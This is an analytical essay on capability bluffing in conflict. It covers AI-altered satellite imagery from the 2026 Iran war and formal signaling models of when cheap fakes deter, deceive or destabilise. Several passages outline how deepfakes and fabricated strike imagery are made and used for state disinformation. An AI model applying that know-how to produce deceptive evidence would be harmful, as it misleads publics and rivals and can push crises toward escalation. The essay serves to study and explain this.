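# Bluffing with AI: how weak actors fake capability and what rivals infer

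## Why weak actors display strength they lack

A capability display is anything that a government, an armed group or a company shows or says to make others believe it can do something, such as a parade, a missile test, footage of a strike or a benchmark score. If the sender lacks the capability, the display is a bluff. Bluffs appeal most to weak actors, meaning those whose real capability falls short of what they want rivals to believe. Bluffing is old, but it has become easier in the last few years because generative AI (software that produces images, video, audio or text on request) lets almost anyone make a convincing picture of something that never happened.

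During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the Tehran Times, a state-aligned English-language daily, posted two satellite images on X that purported to show an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the "before" image to a Google Earth view of an American naval base in Bahrain, dated February 2025. The "after" image was an AI-altered version of the same view. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026), a report for the news agency AFP, noted that a row of parked cars was in identical positions in both. The post, which had over 950,000 views by late March, exaggerated a real success. Genuine images from the satellite company Planet Labs confirmed that an Iranian attack had damaged at least one of the actual radar's three arrays, according to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile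 Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* (2026).

### Private information and reasons to misrepresent it

Most work on why rivals mislead each other about their strength goes back to James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon asked why governments go to war even though war destroys things that both sides value. Two rational governments should always prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it expects from fighting, without the destruction.

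In Fearon's example, two states bargain over $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting ($50 less the $20 cost), so both would accept any split that gives each at least $30. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 gives both that much.

Now suppose state B privately knows that it would win a war only one time in five. B then expects to gain nothing from war, while its rival, A, expects to gain $60, so an informed A would never concede more than $40. If B can persuade A that the odds are even, A expects only $30 from war, and B can hold out for as much as $70, which is $30 more than before. A bluff can also backfire. If B demands $60 and A does not believe the display, A fights, because it expects $60 from war and would get only $40 by accepting.

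Fearon then asks how rational governments could disagree about the odds. He adopts the economist John Harsanyi's principle that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. Disagreement therefore requires private information, meaning that each side knows something about its weapons, its plans or its public's patience that the other does not. Sharing this information would remove the disagreement and reveal a bargain, but governments withhold it because each also wants better terms. A government that exaggerates its strength may deter a future challenge or extract a concession. Sometimes a state instead hides its strength because disclosure would make its forces vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack.

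Fearon uses a small model to show why asking the other side what it would fight for does not help. State A chooses how much to take from state B, and B either accepts the loss or goes to war. Before A moves, B may announce anything it likes about what it would fight for. If A took less after a tough announcement, every B would make one, whether or not it was willing to fight, and A would learn nothing from it. In equilibrium (where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone), A makes the same demand whatever B announces, so the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent. The result leaves aside cases in which A picks its demand at random, and Fearon concedes that such announcements can matter in some other kinds of bargaining.

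Announcements start to carry information when the government making them gives something up or puts something at risk. Fearon names five common ways to do this: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country, and exposing leaders to political consequences at home if their words prove false.

The argument so far assumes rational leaders. Fearon accepts that real leaders may also misjudge a war because nationalist feeling carries them away, as the historian Geoffrey Blainey thought, or because war is so complicated that two competent staffs with the same information can reach different answers. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that perceptual biases and organizational interests influence which indicators people find credible, so a state's political leaders and its intelligence services may read the same rival differently.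 A bluff might therefore fool a president but not the president's analysts, or the reverse.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

In this literature, a signal is any message or act that a sender chooses knowing that an observer will draw conclusions from it. Some signals are harder or riskier for a liar to send than others.

Cheap talk is equally easy to send whether it is true or false. In the radar episode, for example, the Tehran Times relayed a statement from Iran's Revolutionary Guards on February 28, 2026 that the radar "was completely destroyed", with no image attached, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026). The Guards could have issued that statement after a perfect strike, a near miss or no strike at all. The glossary in *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a cheap-talk game more technically as one where the players' preferences "do not depend directly on signals". In such a game,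 a message makes players better or worse off only through what the observer does after hearing it.

A costly signal is harder for a weak sender to send than for a strong one. If a parade costs a weak army as much as a strong one, an observer learns only that the state can pay for parades. A long-range missile test is more informative, because a state that has the missile uses up just one, while a state without it would first have to develop it.

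A weak actor bluffs to gain the benefits of appearing capable without having the capability. The bluff works when the observer thinks the display was harder to fake than it was.

### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), 25 years before Fearon's article. Jervis used "signal" more narrowly than economists do, for statements and acts that an honest sender and a liar can produce with equal ease. An index, by contrast, is evidence that the observer believes the sender cannot manipulate. Jack Snyder writes in *Robert Jervis* that indices are "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". An ambassador's promise is a signal, while the number of tanks a border guard counts is ordinarily an index, although an army can inflate that count with plywood decoys.

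Snyder treats Jervis's distinction between signals and indices as an earlier version of the one between cheap talk and costly signals. The two largely overlap, but a display's cost is a fact about the sender, while its status as an index depends on what the observer believes about the sender, and that belief can be out of date. This difference matters for AI because people may go on treating a kind of evidence as impossible to manipulate for years after manipulating it has become easy.

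People long trusted photographs, satellite images and working demonstrations, though these never fully deserved it. DW recalls that Russia faked satellite imagery of the Malaysian airliner downed in 2014. Still, a good fake took skill and time, and most viewers assumed that nobody had bothered. Brady Africk, an analyst who works from publicly available imagery, told DW that many people think satellite images are hard to forge because they are complex to capture, but "there's no such link". Africk is describing, almost in Jervis's terms, a mistaken belief about an index.

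Generative AI widens the gap between what rivals believe about a weak actor and the facts. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) described a system, built from free, publicly available code, that could make a video of a chosen person saying whatever its user wanted. It needed a headshot and an audio clip of the target, plus a 15-to-20-minute recording of a stand-in. The paper estimated that the hardware might cost no more than $10,000, and that the intelligence agency of virtually any country could do the same with little difficulty. By 2026, DW found, AI tools had made it trivial to add destruction to a real image from Google Earth or Bing Maps. In Jervis's terms, a picture of a burning base used to be an index that the base was burning, and it is now closer to a statement that it is.

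Observers who collect their own pictures can still catch a fake. When images circulated that appeared to show the civilian terminal at Niamey airport, in Niger, on fire, Chopra reports that the satellite company Vantor's own imagery helped confirm they were fabricated. Giancarlo Fiorella, an investigator who works with visual evidence, said in a 2025 talk reported in *Visual Investigations in the Age of AI Manipulation* that the core methods of verification remain intact, but that synthetic media (images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or altered) make the work slower and more expensive. Professionals are sometimes fooled, and the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* refers to fabricated footage that major international newsrooms had validated. Ordinary viewers are worse placed. As fakes multiplied during the Iran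 war, many commercial satellite companies restricted public access to high-resolution images so that nobody could use them for targeting, which also removed the easiest way for the public to check what they saw.

Once everyone knows that footage can be faked, a government that has lost a base, or whose soldiers have committed a crime, can also dismiss real footage of the event as AI-made. Byman and colleagues call this benefit the "liar's dividend", a term they take from Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron.

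### What bluffers want and who is watching

Fearon identifies two motives for exaggeration, deterring a rival government and winning concessions from it. Bluffers also have other aims, each of which requires a different group of people to believe the display.

| What the bluffer wants | Who has to believe the display | What believers then do |
|---|---|---|
| To deter an attack | The rival's leaders and military | Hold back |
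| To win concessions | The rival's negotiators, and any mediators | Settle for less |
| To raise morale | The bluffer's own troops and public | Keep fighting and put up with losses |
| To recruit | Possible fighters, donors and allies | Join, or send money |
| To sell arms | Foreign defense ministries | Place orders |
| To attract investment | Investors, and people a company hopes to hire | Put in money or work |

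Byman and colleagues note that armies depend on recruits, financial backing and high morale, and that insurgents also rely on sympathetic civilians for food and safe passage. An insurgent group that appears to be losing may run short of all of these at once.

In the radar case, the American military was probably the audience least likely to be fooled, because its commanders knew the condition of their own radar. Iranians who wanted good news were more likely to believe the image, as were people in the Gulf states, who had reason to wonder how much protection an American base gave them. But posts on X spread beyond their intended readers, and AFP found this image circulating in multiple languages.

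Outside governments find it hard to interpret displays of strength that may be fake. Regimes often aim disinformation mainly at their own people, as Byman and colleagues observe, but a rival's analysts see the same material and have to fit it into their threat assessment, a judgment of what the regime can do and what it intends. Even genuine evidence can be inconclusive. Photographs that The Aviationist (2026) examined in April showed burnt components and wiring at a radar in Qatar, but it was impossible to tell from them whether the radar could be repaired.

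A fake made for a home audience can do harm abroad whether or not the rival believes it. A rival that believes it may think its own position is worse than it is, which endangers crisis stability, the degree to which neither side in a confrontation feels pressed to strike first. If the rival sees through the fake but the home public does not, the bluffer's leaders may have trouble accepting terms that would look absurd to people who think they are winning. Fearon's fifth way of making a message costly, punishment at home for leaders whose words prove false, then operates by accident. Leaders may even deceive themselves. Byman and colleagues cite the warning by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace that authoritarian regimes, which lack institutions to correct them, could fall into an AI-fueled "spiral of delusion".

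### The two roles of AI

In the Tehran Times case, AI supplied the evidence for a claimed capability, an Iranian drone strike. AI can also be the claimed capability. A defense ministry might announce a drone swarm that picks its own targets, or a company might announce a model that finds security flaws no human team could find. Such claims often concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AI can also play both roles in one display, as in an AI-generated video of an AI-guided swarm.

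An observer with a satellite can check a radar by photographing its known location again. Observers can see a model's abilities only when somebody runs it on a task, and before release the developer decides who may do that and which results to publish.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which has studied how policymakers can credibly reveal and assess intentions in AI, points out that private companies lead much of the innovation and may have different motives from their home states. A foreign government may therefore mistake a laboratory's sales pitch for a measure of national power. CSET expects the risks of miscalculation and inadvertent escalation to grow as governments and companies compete to deploy more capable systems.

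Claims about AI also raise the commitment problem, the other main cause of war that Fearon identified, in which two sides cannot strike a bargain because one of them would later have reason to break it. A rising state may sincerely promise to be gentle once it is strong, but its rival has no way to hold it to the promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's causes contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that the commitment problem contributes more. If that is right, exaggerating progress in AI is a riskier bluff than exaggerating a missile force, because a rival that believes in the missiles has a reason to stay away, while one that believes a decisive AI system is a year off has a reason to attack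 or sabotage the other side before it becomes stronger.

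## Models of what an observer should believe when faking gets cheaper

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence worked out when an observer can trust a costly signal. The observer is an employer who cannot see how productive job applicants are and looks at their education instead. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer, and y units of education cost them y in money and effort. More productive workers are worth 2, and the same education costs them half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

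A less productive worker stays out of school if 2 − y* is less than 1, so the bar y* has to be above 1. A more productive worker enrolls if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so the bar has to be below 2. Any bar between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers, even though school in this example makes nobody more productive. Economists call this a separating outcome because the workers' choices reveal which kind they are. In a pooling outcome, both kinds make the same choice and the employer learns nothing. If a diploma were equally hard for both groups to get, the employer would learn nothing from it, just as a rival learns nothing from a parade that any army can stage.

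Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal that governments send. Mobilizing troops sinks costs, because the money is gone whatever happens next. A public commitment ties a leader's hands, because people at home will punish a retreat. In the equilibria of Fearon's games, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because a determined leader can choose to spend or stake more than a bluffer would. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted it was a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case.

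AI-generated footage fits neither the sunk-cost nor the hand-tying mechanism well. It costs almost nothing to make, and it commits a leader only if somebody will later punish the leader for it.

### A worked example

Suppose a sender is strong with probability 0.3, and this is the observer's prior before it sees any display. The observer gains 1 by attacking a weak sender, loses 1 by attacking a strong one, and gets 0 by holding back, so it attacks whenever it thinks the sender is more likely weak than strong. The sender loses 10 if attacked, whether it is strong or weak.

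Before the observer decides, the sender can make a display, such as a video of a new missile in flight. A strong sender has the missile and can film it for free, while a weak sender has to pay c to fake the video.

Without displays, the observer would attack everyone, because its average gain would be 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.

Now suppose displays are possible and c is above 10. No weak sender fakes, because it would lose more by faking than by being attacked. Every display is genuine, so the observer holds back when it sees one and attacks otherwise. The observer gains 0.7 on average, and strong senders are safe.

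This arrangement breaks down when c is below 10. If the observer trusted every display, every weak sender would pay c to avoid a loss of 10. But if they all faked, only 30% of displays would be genuine, so the observer would attack anyway and the fakers would have paid c for nothing. In the stable outcome, only some weak senders fake and the observer trusts displays only some of the time. Two conditions determine how often each happens.

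- The weak fake just often enough to leave the observer undecided. If a fraction f of them fake, genuine displays make up 0.3 of all encounters and fakes make up 0.7f. These are equal when f is 3/7.
- The observer holds back just often enough to leave the weak undecided. A weak sender who makes no display loses 10 for certain. One who fakes loses c, plus 10 if the observer attacks anyway. If the observer holds back with probability h, the two losses are equal when h is c/10.

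At c = 1, the observer therefore holds back after only 10% of displays, and it attacks strong senders who show a real missile 90% of the time.

The 90% is better read as the sender's uncertainty about what the observer will do, because governments do not decide on war at random. When the observer's evidence is evenly balanced, small things the sender cannot see, such as a cabinet's mood or a general's advice, determine its choice.

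| Cost of a fake (c) | Weak senders who fake | Chance of attack on a strong sender | Encounters that end in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | None | 0% | 70% |
| 9 | 3 in 7 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 3 in 7 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 3 in 7 | 90% | 94% |

As the cost of faking falls from 10 toward 0, the share of weak senders who fake stays at three in seven. The observer's posterior probability that a display is genuine also stays at exactly 0.5, but its willingness to act on the display changes.

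Of the two types, only the strong do worse as c, the cost of a fake, falls below 10. Their expected loss is 10 − c, which is 9 when c is 1. The weak lose 10 on average at every value of c, because they spend on fakes whatever they save by sometimes escaping an attack. As soon as c falls below 10, the observer's average gain drops from 0.7 to 0.4, which is what it would get by ignoring displays altogether.

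Fewer encounters end in violence when fakes cost 9 than when faking is impossible, because fakes at that price are affordable but still convincing enough to deter most attacks. Fighting therefore does not increase steadily as fakes get cheaper.

This assumes that strong actors always display their capability, which is reasonable when displaying is free. The model also allows an outcome in which nobody displays, because the observer would ignore any display, and everyone is attacked.

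### When the observer already leans toward believing

Raising the prior to 0.6 reverses the result. Even if every weak sender fakes, 60% of displays are genuine, so the observer holds back. Since a fake always works and costs less than 10, every weak sender makes one and loses only c instead of 10. Strong senders lose nothing.

Here the bluff works even though the observer correctly believes that a sender with a display is strong with probability 0.6. Kartik et al. (2007) reserve the word "deception" for messages that create a false belief that the sender then exploits. They contrast it with bluffing in poker, where a player profits from an opponent's belief that is imprecise but not incorrect, as the weak senders do here.

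In the example, the effect of cheap fakes depends on whether rivals' prior probability that a state is strong is above or below one half. A strong state that its rivals already suspect of weakness has the most to fear from cheap fakes. A weak state with a reputation for strength has the most to gain, though its rivals would have held back even if displays did not exist. Once displays are customary, the weak state still has to produce one, because rivals will conclude that a state without one is weak.

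### Fakes that analysts catch, and fakes that nobody suspects

Suppose the prior probability that a sender is strong is again 0.3, faking lowers a sender's payoff by 1, and the observer's analysts expose 80% of fakes and never reject a genuine display. A weak sender who fakes loses 1 + 10 × 0.8 = 9 on average, less than the 10 it loses by not faking, so all weak senders fake. Genuine displays then come from 0.3 of all senders and unexposed fakes from 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The posterior after an unexposed display is 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68, so the observer holds back and strong senders are safe again, even though every weak sender fakes.

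If the analysts catch fewer than four in seven fakes (57%), the observer cannot trust the displays that pass their checks, and strong senders face attack at least 77% of the time. Just above 57%, strong senders' risk of attack falls to zero. Above 90%, weak senders stop faking because they lose more by it than they gain.

False alarms undermine this somewhat. If the analysts also wrongly reject 10% of genuine displays, the observer attacks those strong senders too, because nearly everything its analysts reject is fake.

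So far the observer has known c, the cost of faking. Suppose c has fallen from above 10 to 1 and the observer has not noticed. It takes every display as proof of strength, with a posterior of 1, when only 0.3 of the senders who display are strong. Every weak sender fakes at a cost of 1 and escapes attack. The observer gains 0, but would gain 0.4 by ignoring displays. This is deception in the strict sense of Kartik et al.

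An observer may take a long time to notice that faking has become easier. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of everyday written messages, found that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their writing, despite the wide use of generative AI. Such messages are very different from missile footage, and intelligence services employ people to be suspicious. Still, the finding suggests that the misplaced trust in satellite images that the analyst Brady Africk described is not an isolated case.

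In this example, weak senders gain and strong ones lose nothing until the observer realizes that faking has become easier. After that, the strong senders start to lose.

Well-informed observers do worse when some other observers are credulous. Suppose one observer in five always holds back after a display. With c at 1, faking saves a weak actor 2 on average even if every other observer attacks, so all weak actors fake. Well-informed observers then know that only 30% of displays are genuine, and they attack after every one.

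### Exaggeration on a sliding scale

Most claims about strength can be exaggerated a little or a lot, and bigger lies usually cost more. A government, for example, can add ten missiles to its count or a thousand. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied a sender whose true strength lies between 0 and 1 and who may claim any number on that scale. In the leading example, the cost of a claim is k times the square of its distance from the truth, so a larger k makes the same lie more costly. Kartik says this cost could come from penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying evidence, or people's dislike of lying. Generative AI mainly reduces the work of falsification, so k can stay well above zero where a liar still expects to be punished if caught.

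In Kartik's equilibria, almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts claims, so a sender who told the truth would look weaker than it is. Weaker senders exaggerate by predictable amounts, so the receiver can still infer their true strength. Above some threshold, all senders make the highest possible claim, 1, and the receiver cannot tell the strong from the fairly strong.

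Some pooling at the top remains however high the lying cost k is. The pool shrinks toward nothing as k rises and spreads down the scale as k falls toward zero, until almost everybody claims the maximum.

In the leading example, let b be how far above the truth the sender would like the receiver's estimate to be. If b is 1, every sender wants to look as strong as possible, which is the usual situation in deterrence. When k is 0.75 or less, they all make the maximum claim and the receiver learns nothing. When k is 2, the cutoff is about 0.35, so roughly the weakest third reveal themselves and everyone else claims to be the strongest.

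Kartik shows that in this model the chance of meeting a credulous receiver works like a cost of lying, because someone who believes every word may overreact to a big exaggeration. This restrains only senders who want a moderate response. A sender who wants to look as strong as possible doesn't have to worry about an overreaction, because a credulous receiver rewards the biggest claim.

*Private Languages* (2026) reports a result by Caskey that when the penalty for lying has a ceiling, pooling can appear at the bottom of the scale instead. A regime that expects to fall if it loses a war may face such a ceiling, since a bigger lie adds little to what it already stands to lose.

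*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) reaches a more comforting answer by removing the ceiling on claims. The sender can report any number, however large, and incurs a penalty of c/2 times the square of the exaggeration. In equilibrium every sender exaggerates by the same amount, β/c, where β is how far the receiver's estimate moves for each unit reported. If β is 0.5, everyone adds 0.5 to the truth when c is 1, and 5 when c falls to 0.1. A receiver who knows this subtracts 5 instead of 0.5 and is just as well informed as before. The reports still contain any imprecision in the language itself, but lowering c adds none.

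Only when c is exactly zero does this kind of communication collapse, because nothing then ties a report to the truth.

Exaggerating still leaves senders worse off, however, by an average of β²/(2c) each. When c falls from 1 to 0.1, that loss rises from 0.125 to 1.25. A given exaggeration then carries a tenth of the penalty, but senders exaggerate much more, because each would do worse as the only one who didn't. A receiver who hasn't noticed the change and still subtracts 0.5 overestimates every sender by 2.25.

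Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider a sender who is worse off if the receiver ends up with a wrong belief, as a business partner or a colleague might be. With such a sender, reports become more informative when lying gets easier, because the sender cares less about literal wording and more about what the receiver will understand. Two governments close to war have little reason to care whether they mislead each other, so the version of the model without this concern fits them better.

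What rivals can infer from a claim therefore depends a good deal on whether the claim has a maximum. An inflated count of drones has no natural limit, so rivals can learn to discount it by a constant. A picture of a destroyed radar already shows the most damage possible, and claims of this kind work like the missile video in the worked example.

### How AI assistance changes the cost of standing out

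Spence's example shows why strong actors may have to spend more when faking gets cheaper. Suppose a new tool cuts the less productive workers' cost of education from y to 0.6y, while the more productive workers' cost stays at 0.5y. To keep the less productive workers from qualifying, employers must now require an education level above 1.67 instead of 1. The more productive workers then have to spend at least 0.83 to prove themselves, up from 0.5, though they are no more productive than before. If the tool makes the two groups' costs equal, no education requirement can separate them.

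*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) builds this into a full model that includes the companies selling the AI tool. Applicants of high or low ability produce an "artifact", such as a cover letter, by hand or with AI, and the employer cannot see which method they used. AI saves everyone effort, but it saves low-ability applicants more, which narrows the effort gap between the two groups. Employers can also use a "hard signal" that AI cannot help with, such as a supervised work trial, but their capacity for it is limited.

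One of Vaccari's numerical cases shows how pooling arises, where able and less able applicants produce the same quality and an observer can't tell them apart. Four in five applicants are able, and the difference between the top and bottom rating is worth 1. Producing a unit of quality by hand costs a less able applicant 10 and an able one 8. Editing AI output costs them 0.01 and 0.002 respectively, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.008. The AI company charges a flat fee of about 0.35 and nothing per use.

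In equilibrium, all applicants submit a letter of the same modest quality, 0.035, and complete the whole trial. Less able applicants buy the AI tool, while able ones write by hand. The employer can't tell them apart, so it gives everyone the average rating of 0.8.

An able applicant could still prove their ability in principle. But the tool lets anyone reach a quality of up to 0.5 with almost no effort, so the applicant would have to do the rest by hand to reach about 0.53, fifteen times the quality of the shared letter. The extra effort would lower the applicant's payoff by 0.33, while the better rating would raise it by only 0.2, so the able applicant keeps sending the shared letter.

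In Vaccari's model, pooling therefore requires that the less able find the shared signal worth sending, and that the able would lose more by standing out than they would gain from being recognized. The second condition is easier to meet when most senders are able, because being taken for average is then not so bad, so a high prior that a sender is able favors pooling, as in the worked example. Pooling is sometimes only partial, with some of the less able copying the able and the rest giving up and revealing themselves.

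Pooling also depends on how companies price the tool. When two or more companies sell the same tool, and competition removes the membership fee and brings the usage price down to cost, Vaccari finds that applicants separate again and the employer learns everyone's ability. Able applicants then have to write more elaborate letters than they would if a single seller charged a markup that still left the two groups distinguishable. In another example, a company improves its tool for both groups. The quality that able applicants must reach rises by 17% and the resources that go into signaling rise by 3%, although the employer could already tell everybody apart.

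The pricing result may not carry over well to military bluffs, because a subscription fee matters little to a government's media office and anyone can download a capable image model for free. The reasoning about how strong actors distinguish themselves does carry over. When weak actors can copy what used to be sufficient proof, strong ones must either provide much more of it or find another kind.

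In Vaccari's model, able applicants rely first on the trial, which is far easier for them than for impostors, and use the letter only for what the trial leaves undecided. If employers can run a long enough trial, it separates the applicants by itself and nobody buys AI help. Among rivals, the nearest equivalents are an on-site inspection or a missile test that the other side tracks with its own radar. For a claimed AI system, the equivalent is a test that outsiders design and run.

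In the worked example, when a fake costs 1, a strong sender expects to lose 9, so it would gain by paying any amount below 9 for proof that no weak sender could copy. When a fake costs more than 10, the same sender would pay nothing, because its free video is enough. Cheap fakes can therefore leave strong senders much worse off even when the observer is as well informed as before. Strong senders may also decide against offering proof if it would show a rival where to strike, which is one reason to hide strength.

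Adding some verification does not always help. A longer trial can end full pooling but leave partial pooling. Vaccari also constructs a case in which adding a trial makes matters worse. With no trial, the company sells its tool to able applicants and the employer can tell everyone apart. With a trial nine-tenths as long as full separation requires, able applicants need much less AI help, so the company earns more by pricing its tool for the less able, and everyone pools. This result depends on the seller adjusting its prices in response to the trial, so it is more relevant to hiring platforms than to arms inspectors.

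### Can generated displays replace real ones?

*Synthetic Deterrence* (2026), a paper for the British International Studies Association's June conference, proposes that AI has created a new form of coercion in which generated simulations replace traditional demonstrations of capability. It starts from economist Thomas Schelling's description of deterrence as the manipulation of shared risk. The paper argues that deterrence becomes a contest over perception, with less need to project force, and that the same techniques make crises less stable by eroding trust in signals and speeding up decisions.

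The models support the claim about trust, which makes the claim about replacement hard to defend. In the worked example, a fake that costs c to generate deters with probability c/10, so cheaper fakes deter less. At c = 1, a weak sender who fakes escapes attack one time in ten, and the expected benefit equals the cost of the fake. Generated displays therefore do not replace real ones when the observer understands the technology.

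An observer who has not noticed that c fell will believe a generated display and be deterred by it until they learn better. An observer with a prior above one half will also hold back, but would have done so even if displays did not exist.

High stakes have a similar effect to a high prior. Suppose the observer loses 9 instead of 1 by attacking a strong sender, as it might if strength means nuclear weapons. The observer then attacks only if the chance that the sender is strong is below 10%. With a prior of 0.3, every sender is safe, and every weak one makes its easy fake because not faking would reveal its weakness. The observer holds back because it fears a catastrophic mistake, and the fake images only keep weak senders from standing out, though to an onlooker this would look like highly successful synthetic deterrence.

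These models leave out one possibility that would support the thesis. Their observers start with a probability for every kind of sender, but a fabricated video might suggest something the rival had never considered, such as a weapon nobody knew to look for. An observer who had never assigned it a probability has no rule for updating. The models also leave out time, so they can't be used to tell whether generated displays rush leaders into decisions.

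### Where real cases depart from the models

The worked example has a single observer, who cares only about the odds. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli Knesset and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved the leaders judged another state to be. But the leaders differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and the differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy more than their military or political experience. A sender facing such a group does not know whether the person deciding has a prior of 0.3 or 0.6. If the two are equally likely and a fake costs 1, the chance of meeting an observer with the higher prior is enough to make faking worthwhile. Every weak sender therefore fakes, and an observer with the lower prior is right to attack despite the signal.

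Fakes can also raise morale at home, which can make them worth producing even if they deter no rival. Suppose a fake costs 1 to make and is worth 2 to the sender in morale. All weak senders now fake, so only 30% of displays are genuine. The skeptical observer attacks after every display, and a strong sender's genuine display gives it no protection. A propaganda office can therefore ruin the credibility of real evidence without ever having considered the foreign rival.

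The models also assume that both sides know the payoffs, including c. In practice the cost of a convincing fake differs between a militia with a laptop and an intelligence service with a studio, and observers must guess which they face. *Private Languages* mentions work by Frankel and Kartik (2019) on this kind of problem, in which the sender privately knows how good it is at gaming the signal. The signal the observer sees then mixes real strength with skill at faking.

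Experiments most directly contradict the assumption that observers are fully rational. Kartik et al. cite laboratory studies in which people responded to the same message with very different degrees of strategic sophistication. Kartik notes that people also tend to reveal more truth than the theory of costless messages predicts. Neither finding has a simple implication, since credulous observers help bluffers but credulity is reasonable when senders are honest.

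The employer in Spence's signaling model can check its beliefs in a way that rival states cannot. It hires many people, sees how productive they are, and corrects its beliefs until they match the facts. Online hiring is close to this, so *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) can model a market in which free tailored writing has made applications uninformative and employers have adjusted. A government that sees footage of a fake missile and holds back never finds out that there was no missile. It can go on trusting such footage for years, and the weak actor that fooled it has good reason to keep quiet.

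## Models of when to show strength, hide it or provoke a strike

The senders in the models so far all want to look as strong as they can. In the autumn of 1950, the Chinese government hid its strength instead. An American-led United Nations force was advancing through North Korea toward the Chinese border, and China had threatened to intervene. By late November it had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, a force that might have made the Americans hesitate had they known about it. But the soldiers marched along mountain roads and hid during the day, and officers could shoot anyone who moved while an aircraft was overhead. The American command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced its 440,000 troops. On November 24 General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive that he hoped would bring the troops home by Christmas, and a Chinese counterattack defeated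 it.

### Why a strong state may feign weakness

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) uses this episode to explain why a government that wanted to deter an advance would hide the force most likely to deter it. While bargaining in a crisis, a strong state wants its rival to believe it is strong. But if bargaining fails, it would rather the rival had thought it weak, because a rival that expects an easy war won't prepare as well.

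In Slantchev's model, a state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and its rival either accepts or fights. A rival that fights also chooses whether to make extra preparations. Suppose the two sides dispute something worth 100, each loses 5 if they fight, and the rival loses another 15 if it prepares. A strong state wins 90% of the time against an unprepared rival and 70% against a prepared one. For a weak state, the figures are 20% and 10%. The rival therefore benefits from preparing only against a strong state.

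In one equilibrium of this example, weak states always demand 60, while strong states sometimes demand 60 and sometimes 90. Only a strong state asks for 90, so the rival prepares for war and rejects that demand 80% of the time. It rejects a demand for 60 only 40% of the time, and then it fights unprepared. A strong state averages 70 with either demand, because asking for 90 gets it more if the rival accepts, but it does better in a war if it asked for 60.

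A strong state pretends to be weak less often when its rival is more confident that it is strong. If the rival's prior probability that the state is strong is 0.6, a strong state makes the modest demand two times in three. If the prior is 0.8, it does so only one time in four, because the rival would start preparing against modest demands if too many of them came from strong states.

Weak states benefit when some strong states hide their strength. If every strong state revealed itself, a weak one could safely ask for only 25, but with some strong states hiding, weak states average 42. In the worked example with the missile video, a state that made no display looked weak because a strong state lost nothing by displaying its strength. When a strong state could lose the advantage of surprise by making a display, silence reveals much less, and a weak actor may do well enough by saying nothing.

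Slantchev thinks democracies are at a disadvantage because public debate tends to reveal whether their leaders are willing to fight. A determined democratic leader must therefore run a higher risk of war to get the same terms as a dictator who can hide his resolve. The benefit of hiding strength may also explain secret defensive alliances, which cannot deter an attacker but leave it unprepared for the ally.

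The argument explains China's behavior in 1950 only if China preferred deterrence to war. Some historians think China was eager to fight. If so, its secrecy needs no special explanation. Slantchev rejects their view.

### What a display gives away

Outside a crisis, surprise matters less and reputation matters more. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, studied long peacetime rivalries in which a state has a capability that works only while it is secret, such as a way of tracking enemy submarines. If the state reveals the capability, the rival may find a countermeasure, but the rival can't be impressed by a capability it doesn't know about. Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated and when they doubt that the adversary could counter it, whereas most earlier scholars thought states would nearly always hide such capabilities.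 Duplication matters because a state with only one way to find submarines has more to lose by revealing it than a state with several.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objected that a military can reveal part of a capability and hide the rest. For example, a navy can reveal that it can hit ships from a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret. Holmes also pointed out that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because nobody can practice with it under realistic conditions.

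Displays can also favor the weaker side. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who observed that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while American ships kept missiles in silos inside the hull. The Soviet ships therefore looked more formidable, even though the American technology was far superior.

A strong state does well to reveal what a weapon can do while hiding how it works, but this practice also gives bluffers good cover. A weak actor can announce the range of a missile it does not have and refuse to discuss the details, just as a navy that had the missile would. The risk of losing a secret holds back the strong state but not the bluffer, who has no missile secrets to protect.

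Sometimes the sender wants the rival to respond. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that revealing a capability can provoke competitors into spending money on defenses against something they only partly understand. A convincing fake might do the same, but the weak actor would still lack the weapon and would face a rival with new defenses.

### Leaving the rival in doubt

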